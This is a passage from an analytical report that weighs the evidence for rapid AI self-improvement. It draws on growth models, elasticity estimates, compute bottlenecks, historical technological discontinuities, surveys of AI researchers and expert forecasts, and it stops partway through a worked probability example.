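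In the very long run, as some writers have argued, a self-improving system's growth must either fade or explode unless diminishing returns follow a very precise law. This is a poor guide to the next few years, because small differences in p have little effect over that time. After five years, A is about 20 with p = 0.9, 32 with p = 1 and 70 with p = 1.1, or 4.3, 5 and 6.1 doublings. That difference would be hard to detect in real data.

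Accelerating growth can also take a long time to become rapid. With p = 1.1, the first twelve-month period with three doublings begins after about nine years, when A has already grown 21,000-fold. A sudden speed-up can bring more than three doublings in its first year, even if it then fades. Suppose automation makes k ten times as large while p is only 0.5. The first year brings 4.3 doublings, or more than four years of progress, even though r is well below 1. The second year brings 1.7 doublings and the third about 1. Ord makes a similar point about safety, that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

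### Growth that outruns every exponential

In equations of the form dA/dt = k × A^p, growth that eventually outpaces every exponential always reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this need not happen with other equations. If dA/dt = A × ln A, growth is doubly exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10¹⁶ after four, but it remains finite at every date.

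Such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, for instance because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers this a narrow case, since slightly more duplication or slightly harder ideas would prevent it. But he also finds a more general reason to expect growth without an asymptote: real improvements arrive in separate rounds.

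### Generation time

The generation time is how long one round takes, from the current system to the better one that starts the next round. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however quickly the gains grow. Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity.

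The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. In it, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. If the nth round instead took 1/n years, 100 rounds would take 5.2 years and 1,000 rounds 7.5 years, and the total would have no limit because the rounds would not get shorter quickly enough.

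Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, since every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, the pace settles at one doubling every three months after four doublings and 3.75 years. Growth is then exponential, but progress is eight times as fast as at the start. A minimum generation time therefore rules out an asymptote, but self-improvement could still be rapid.

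Ord derives a plausible sequence of phases from this. Growth is exponential at first, driven by human research. The growth rate then rises as AI shortens each round. When rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it levels off as the technology approaches its limits, which could come from the algorithms, the chips or the available data, and may lie far below the highest possible intelligence.

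It would be hard to tell from measurements which phase had begun. If some measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the growth rate would clearly be rising, but capability would still be finite at every date even if that pattern continued forever. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks that a computer can check.

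### How the limit applies to the four classes

The table shows how much each round would have to improve efficiency for efficiency to double three times within a year, if every round helped equally. The one-minute round is an illustration. The other round lengths are those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, self-training in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, and a three-month training run.

| Class | Time for one round | Rounds in a year | Gain needed per round |
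|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-rewriting program | 1 minute | 526,000 | 0.0004% |
| 2. Frozen model that rewrites its scaffold | 4 hours | 2,190 | 0.095% |
| 3. Fixed-structure learner | 2 days | 183 | 1.1% |
| 4. System that trains a successor | 3 months | 4 | 68% |

Short rounds run out of improvements sooner than long ones, even though a gain of 0.095% looks easier to achieve than one of 68%. In the self-training experiments, performance peaked and then fell within 15 rounds. Ord thinks scaffold improvements would probably level off quickly too if the model stayed the same, because a loop that takes seconds changes only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. Training a successor leaves more room for improvement.

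Each successor could also make the next one faster to train. Suppose each round takes 10% less time than the last, starting from three months. In theory, an infinite number of rounds would fit into 30 months. In the first year, though, there would be time for almost five rounds instead of four. A training run would take less than a week only after 25 rounds, which would take more than two years. In practice, training time would probably reach a minimum before then.

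### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the delay between rounds into the growth equation itself. His condition for acceleration resembles the one for an epidemic, which grows if each infected person infects more than one other. He defines a reproduction number,

R = χ × a / σ.

Here, a is how strongly a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of this benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further research. Suppose a one-unit gain in capability could raise research productivity by 30% but would make further research 10% harder. If half of the benefit remains, R is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.5, and gains grow from one round to the next. If only a quarter remains, R is 0.75 and the gains shrink.

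The delay before a gain speeds up research limits how fast this can happen. If the delay is τ years, a small lead can grow at a rate of at most ln R / τ per year. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least ten months to double. With R = 1.1, it takes more than three and a half years. More researchers or chips raise the overall pace, but in the basic version of the model they do not change R. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself, and progress may look ordinary when the loop has just begun to do so.

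Burtsev illustrates the model with scenarios that differ only in the strength of the feedback. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit of the current technology and superintelligence at 80% of the way.

| Feedback strength a | R at the start | Years until AGI | Years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
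| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

These scenarios are not forecasts, since Burtsev chose the first date to match expert surveys and states that nobody has measured the parameter a directly. With a = 0.5, R never exceeds 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. With a = 15, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than six months. In every scenario R eventually falls towards zero, because research becomes extremely hard near the limit. A new type of architecture could move that limit and start another period of acceleration.

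Burtsev also applies the model to several companies at once. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each one's advances also help the other with a strength of 0.4, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Someone measuring only one company could therefore find that its own loop is too weak to sustain itself, even while the loop across the industry is strong enough.

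### The condition as a product of three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related condition in September 2026 and expressed it in quantities that AI companies could measure. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

(returns to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

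Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index that Anthropic adapted for its own use. The index is logarithmic, so a fixed number of points stands for a fixed ratio. In past models, multiplying training computation by 2.7 has raised the score by about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, the third factor is about 6.5. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year.

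The middle factor must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised research productivity by 15%.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In the spring 2026 staff survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Reaching 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

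The 9% figure is a rough calculation and could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and the engineers who reported it were using Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. An average over 16 points could also be much lower than the figure for the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

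The calculation also predates METR's November report, but that report does not replace the 9%, because METR measured the pace at a company whose staff and computing power were still growing. The condition concerns what would happen if they stopped growing.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The 15% threshold depends heavily on r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) looked for evidence about r in the history of software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the estimates in both papers imply that algorithmic progress would not accelerate without an additional feedback loop. In the growth equation, this means β is above zero, so a constant human workforce would progress ever more slowly. r could still exceed 1, because the loop through AI labour adds λ to the exponent.

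Another way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, but researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, becomes three times as efficient each year. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the figure for the whole development process at 3.5, and Ho (2026) put it at 10. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining improved only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If research effort tripled each year, these figures lead to very different thresholds:

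| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Implied r | Gain in research needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point is enough for self-sustaining acceleration if algorithms improve tenfold a year, but not if they improve threefold. Research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort now grows fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, r is only about 0.7. Forecasters can turn a range of such estimates into a probability by running a model many times with different inputs, but the result depends on the range they choose.

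### Whether computing power holds back the loop

Past estimates of r come from years in which companies added researchers and chips together. In a loop driven only by software, AI labour would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same. Testing new ideas takes computing power. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments.

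How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low if two inputs are useful only together and high if one can easily replace the other. Suppose labour and experiments are equally important at first, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while the computing power for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
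|---|---|
| 0 (only useful together) | None |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 2 | 30× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite labour could do no more than double research output. With an elasticity of 1, there is no such ceiling, but the loop is still weaker. If half of research effort consists of experiments on a fixed supply of chips, the effect of AI labour halves. In the earlier example, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the growth exponent p from 1.1 to 0.8.

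The evidence does not show which row is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but got inconclusive results. They suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, or at least asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

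Better algorithms can also ease the shortage. If training a model of a given size takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on it. This helps as long as small experiments remain a good guide to large models. If ideas need testing at the size of the latest models, each experiment takes more compute with every generation.

Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that algorithms have improved mostly in ways that help very large training runs, so these improvements would be worth much less if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that work better in small runs.

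A shortage of data could limit the loop in the same way. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI systems can most easily produce their own training data in mathematics and programming. An AI that improved quickly in those fields might still need real-world experience, which is slow to gather, to improve in others.

The supply of chips can also grow. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two more, in which AI designs better chips and helps to manufacture more of them. Forethought argues that these could lead to very fast progress even if a loop in software alone levelled off, but that they would start more gradually. Because hardware takes years to build, these loops matter more over a decade than within a year.

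Some critics think that spending on chips already explains much of the acceleration at Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that they argue the company's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. But if AI's help has depended on a growing supply of chips for experiments, it would have less effect once that supply stopped growing.

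### Naam's estimate and the replies

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to argue that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures suggest a much smaller gap, since 15% is about 1.7 times 9%.

Most of the difference could come from the assumption about how much AI helps. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak and the other two factors stay the same, each index point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. Over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, research would have become about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Their report doesn't rule out the lower figures, because staff estimates are unreliable and a fourfold gain in engineering would mean a smaller gain in research overall.

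Naam supports his estimate with evidence of diminishing returns. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel helps solve many problems quickly but does little to solve harder ones. This amounts to a low value of λ. With λ = 0.5, a million agents make progress 1,000 times as fast as one agent, but with λ = 0.2 they are only about 16 times as fast, so copying agents adds little to the loop. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, likewise predicts that adding agents and computing power will produce more and more repetition, so progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

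In a test of a related limit, METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. The result comes from a single run on one task and covers one generation of models. A better model might find improvements that these agents missed, and the self-improvement loop depends on that happening.

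*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, sums up the wider debate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam that acceleration has come at a rising cost for each unit of progress. But the essay also cites METR's report, which weakens one of Naam's arguments. In September he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, and METR has since found one at Anthropic. The report does not refute his estimate, because progress can accelerate even if the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself.

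The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects to extrapolating from what AI contributes today. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026, he says, one solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. He expects AI to improve similarly fast at AI research, because that work also rewards persistence in collecting many easy gains. If he is right, the middle factor could rise quickly, and an average over the past two years would badly underestimate it.

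However, the comparison with mathematics fits only the parts of AI research that a computer can check easily. These are mostly small efficiency improvements, which are also the most likely to run out unless each new model can find more. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

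## Historical base rates and the forecasts of experts

Growth models cannot settle how likely rapid self-improvement is, because nobody has measured their most important inputs well. Forecasters can also estimate the likelihood without modeling the mechanism, by asking how often comparable changes have happened before or what people who work on AI expect. These estimates vary greatly depending on which past changes count as comparable and how researchers word their survey questions.

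### Choosing a comparison class

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. Suppose 4 of 50 comparable technologies once made several years of progress in a single year. A forecaster could start with an 8% chance that AI will do the same, then adjust it for evidence about AI itself.

The hard part of estimating a base rate is deciding which past events are comparable. Rapid self-improvement would be a sudden change in the pace of a technology, but it might also be a turning point in economic history or the arrival of a new kind of mind. There are many past cases of sudden technological change, two or three of economic turning points, and arguably one of a new kind of mind. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that people can draw any conclusion they like from history by picking the right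 technology. The best protection is to collect many cases in the same way, including those in which nothing dramatic happened.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

A well-known collection of this kind is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It examines 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

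AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. In its example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress at the old rate, made in five years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump robust if the jump clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
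|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the other events, which include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a pyramid almost five times as tall as any earlier structure.

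The last row's rate of 12 in 38, or 32%, is too high as a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes the sample as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those jumps proved large and robust on closer study, the rate would be 8%.

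Both figures cover long stretches of history, whereas a forecast has to cover a specific period. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which gives about a 0.8% chance of one in the next eight years. However, technology barely changed during most of the years in the data. About 1.4% of new records were large, robust jumps, so one new record a year for eight years would give a chance of about 11%. The same data therefore support starting estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

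These jumps are also much larger than rapid self-improvement requires. A technology that makes three years of progress in one year ends up only two years ahead of its trend, whereas AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years. It found none that large in the two AI trends in its sample, chess ratings and image recognition. But the best chess program of 2008 was about four years ahead of its trend, which might have counted under a two-year threshold.

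The size of a jump also depends on the curve that people expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date, here in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The trend that had seemed to be heading for infinity then ran into a limit, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

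Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until one could cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ships. AI research agents might have a similar threshold if they save little time while people have to supervise them and much more once they can finish a project alone.

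### Lasting changes of pace

A lasting change in the rate of progress resembles rapid self-improvement more closely than a single jump does. Grace found at least one sharp change of this kind in 15 of the 38 trends, or 39%, and in 14 of those 15 the change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The table shows some of the changes.

| Trend | Earlier pace | Later pace | Increase |
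|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4× |
| Flight speed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8× |
| Warmest superconductor | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year | 14× |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91× |

Three of these four changes would count as several years of progress in one year. Sudden speed-ups of threefold or more are therefore not unusual, at least in a sample chosen for sudden changes. But most came from a new device or material, such as the printing press or the jet engine, and none came from a technology that did its own research. They make a rapid speed-up in AI more believable, but they don't show that AI would cause it.

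### Changes in the growth of the world economy

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since around 2000 that the world economy has sped up abruptly twice. He estimates that it doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and a further 60-fold with industry. A third speedup of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

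This is the most dramatic comparison class, but it implies little about timing. The farming economy lasted about 10,000 years and doubled about 11 times in that period. One change in 10,000 years gives a chance of less than 0.1% over the next eight years, while one change in 11 doublings gives about 5%, because eight years is now about half a doubling. Hanson's argument does not imply a fast takeoff either. Both earlier changes took less time than the old economy needed to double once, which today would mean less than 15 years, so a takeoff could last one year or ten and still fit the pattern.

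Two cases are also a very small sample, and the figures for the distant past are rough reconstructions based largely on population estimates. Other economists describe the same history as one smooth curve with no separate jumps, in which the growth rate kept rising until the twentieth century.

Hanson doubts that a single AI system could quickly outpace the rest of the world. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he asked why companies that make productivity tools don't grow explosively, since they can use their own tools to make better ones. Thousands of such companies have existed, and they give a base rate of explosive growth close to zero. *Double Cruxing the AI Foom debate* (agilecaveman, 2018) notes some differences between companies and AI systems. Companies struggle to coordinate their departments and keep their discoveries from competitors, and employees who become rich are harder to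 retain.

Even so, agilecaveman thinks the comparison reveals a real problem, because companies often cannot tell whether a change in how they work is an improvement. Suppose 1% of possible changes help, and a test accepts all of those and 3% of the rest. About three-quarters of the accepted changes would then be useless or harmful. An AI system that redesigned its own research process would need a much better test.

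### The argument from human evolution

Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Some people infer that a small change in design can produce an enormous gain in ability, and that AI could make a similar leap after one or two discoveries. agilecaveman considers this one of the best arguments for a fast takeoff.

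Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply in 2018. He argued that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and being slightly better at technology probably brought the ancestors of chimpanzees little benefit. Once human ancestors could learn enough from one another to make technological ability useful, evolution began to improve that ability, and the result looked sudden. But AI developers try to make every system useful, so if a small change could make a system far more useful, they would probably have found a weaker version of that change earlier.

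Christiano therefore expected what he called a slow takeoff, though many people would call it extremely fast. He meant that the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one year.

His reply is strongest for abilities that companies measure and train for, such as programming, and weaker for research judgement, which has no exact score. An ability that developers cannot easily measure might improve little for years, then quickly once someone finds a way to train it.

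People also disagree about whether human evolution was fast. agilecaveman points out that evolution selects for number of descendants, and that the human population grew continuously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that humans have caused mass extinctions almost instantly by evolutionary standards. Human evolution is only one example, so it can't justify any particular probability. But it shows that general ability can produce sudden results, which is a reason not to start with a probability very close to zero.

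### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked some of them how likely they found the following argument "to be broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

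According to AI Impacts, 299 people answered. Of these, 9% put the probability that the argument is right above 80%, and another 20% chose the next category down. The remaining 71% gave it about an even chance or less. The combined 29% for the top two categories has a margin of sampling error of about five percentage points.

The result does not give the probability of an intelligence explosion. The argument starts from AI doing nearly all research, and someone can accept the argument while doubting that AI will ever do so. On the other hand, the question covered all technology, including fields such as medicine that need slow physical experiments. A researcher could reject a tenfold speed-up across all technology and still expect AI software to advance three times as fast.

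AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, shows how much the wording matters. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within the next two years. The median chance of an explosive rise in global technological progress over the same two years was 20%. These two questions are closer to describing a fast takeoff than the 2023 question is, but the answers are ten years old.

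Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The figures Portfolio reports concern dates and risks, not the chance of an intelligence explosion. The answers again depended strongly on the wording of the question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when all occupations could be automated, the date was 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but jobs consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain.

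The sample also has problems. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. The answers date from December 2024, before AI systems wrote most of the code at those companies.

A more recent poll covered self-improvement directly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Of those who answered, 26.2% said it already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 2.9% said it would never happen.

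The first figure represents only 27 people. The definition also doesn't specify a speed, so the poll cannot show how many of them expect years of progress in months. Some probably had in mind the coding agents that companies already use, and others a system that no longer needs its developers.

### Researchers in companies and universities

Interviews can reveal such differences better than polls. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

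The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which does the same "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grow exponentially. Beyond some point, the process would sustain itself without people. The definition includes no minimum growth rate.

Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most commonly a shortage of computing power. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI.

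Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

One explanation is that company researchers know more. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. METR's findings on unreleased models support the idea that insiders see evidence others lack. The other explanation is selection and incentives. Participants noted that strong believers tend to leave universities for these companies, and that the companies benefit from impressing investors. Academics have incentives too. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

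Percentages from this study are nearly meaningless as estimates of what the whole field thinks, because of its sample. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, 86% did not take part. They found some participants through papers on self-improvement and ten through personal contacts or recommendations. People who find the subject absurd were less likely to be on the list and probably less likely to accept. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus, and their interviews are more useful as a source of the reasons people give for their views.

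### A joint paper by leading researchers

The September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that people should take seriously the possibility of even full automation in that time.

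To estimate what would follow full automation, Chan and colleagues rely partly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that the returns to research, r, are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

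The paper's main conclusion is that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the paper's authors consider it far from certain. Neither statement implies a particular probability. The paper is good evidence that many leading researchers, including several with no stake in an AI company, take the possibility seriously. But the more than 20 people who signed it endorsed a single text rather than making independent forecasts, and people who thought the idea absurd would not have signed.

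### Forecasting panels and individual forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts repeatedly. One question described three possible states of AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI completes years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is only a useful assistant. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability and the slow one 28%.

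A commenter on the announcement argues that the announcement probably misreports these answers. If forecasters were estimating what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, a forecaster could answer 23% for the rapid scenario and still consider it almost impossible. Even if the 23% is a probability, it is the probability that AI reaches a certain level of ability by a certain date, which AI could also do without improving itself.

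Conditional questions avoid some of this confusion. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) how fast AI would progress if certain hypothetical test results came in. Such questions link a forecast to evidence that people can later check. But with groups this small, one person changing their mind can noticeably shift the result.

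Prediction market prices could understate how likely traders think an intelligence explosion is. Someone who bets on one gets paid only after it has happened, when money may matter much less or the market may no longer exist.

Other probabilities come from growth models. Tom Davidson of Forethought has published such estimates, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. These figures depend on the models' assumptions and are not separate evidence.

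Some well-known people have published dates instead of probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that by the spring of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028. A median of 2028 means he saw about a 50% chance of it happening by then. Other members of his team gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Field and colleagues cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that diminishing returns and other basic constraints prevent an explosion. Naam's claim in September 2026 that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak also implies a low probability for the near future, though Naam was describing the loop's present strength, not estimating a probability.

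Christiano's recent statements are harder to interpret. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is consistent with his argument for a slow takeoff, since people could lose control of AI even if progress were fairly gradual.

### The record of earlier forecasts

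Company leaders have been among the most optimistic forecasters. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Leaders have access to unreleased models, but they also need investors and staff to believe in fast progress. Their forecasts deserve more weight when they share data to support them.

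The wider research community has made the opposite mistake. AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by these dates:

| Survey | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Every revision was towards an earlier date. People who make full use of the available evidence should revise their forecasts in both directions, so this pattern suggests that researchers have been too slow to react, though it is not conclusive because the surveys did not all reach the same people. The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

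Kokotajlo's group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier. In November, the group released an update that, judging by its title as listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), predicts that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "After All".

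Forecasters should revise their estimates as often as the evidence warrants. But when a central estimate moves by several years and then back within about a year, nobody should treat any of the dates as precise.

Most of these forecasts are about when AI will reach some level, and a forecaster who is wrong about that could still be right about how fast it will advance afterwards. No one has a track record on takeoff speed, because no takeoff has happened yet. The nearest test so far is this year's pace of research. By METR's central figures for Anthropic, AI is contributing more than Greenblatt had predicted. This is only moderate evidence against the more cautious forecast, because METR's estimate is so uncertain.

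## How to build a probability from the evidence

No single kind of evidence determines how likely rapid self-improvement is. The theorems leave the question open, most of the experiments used small models, and the growth models depend on inputs that nobody has measured well. A forecaster can still estimate the probability by splitting the question into parts, giving each part a probability and combining them. Most errors come from leaving parts out or treating dependent parts as independent, and either mistake can change the result by a factor of two.

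### A claim that can turn out false

The example below uses the claim that before 2050, AI will make at least as much progress in some 12-month period, mainly through its own work, as it would in five years at the average pace of 2020 to 2025. This requires more progress than the three years' worth in earlier examples, but the deadline is also later.

One way to measure a year of AI progress is by the growth in effective compute, which is the computation used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that this computation has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. Five years at this rate would multiply it by 12⁵, or about 250,000.

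For the claim to be true, if training computation grew fourfold as usual during the 12 months, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about 62,000. At a threefold improvement per year, that is ten years of algorithmic progress. Software research would therefore have to go about ten times as fast as it has in the past, even though the claim is for only five years of progress.

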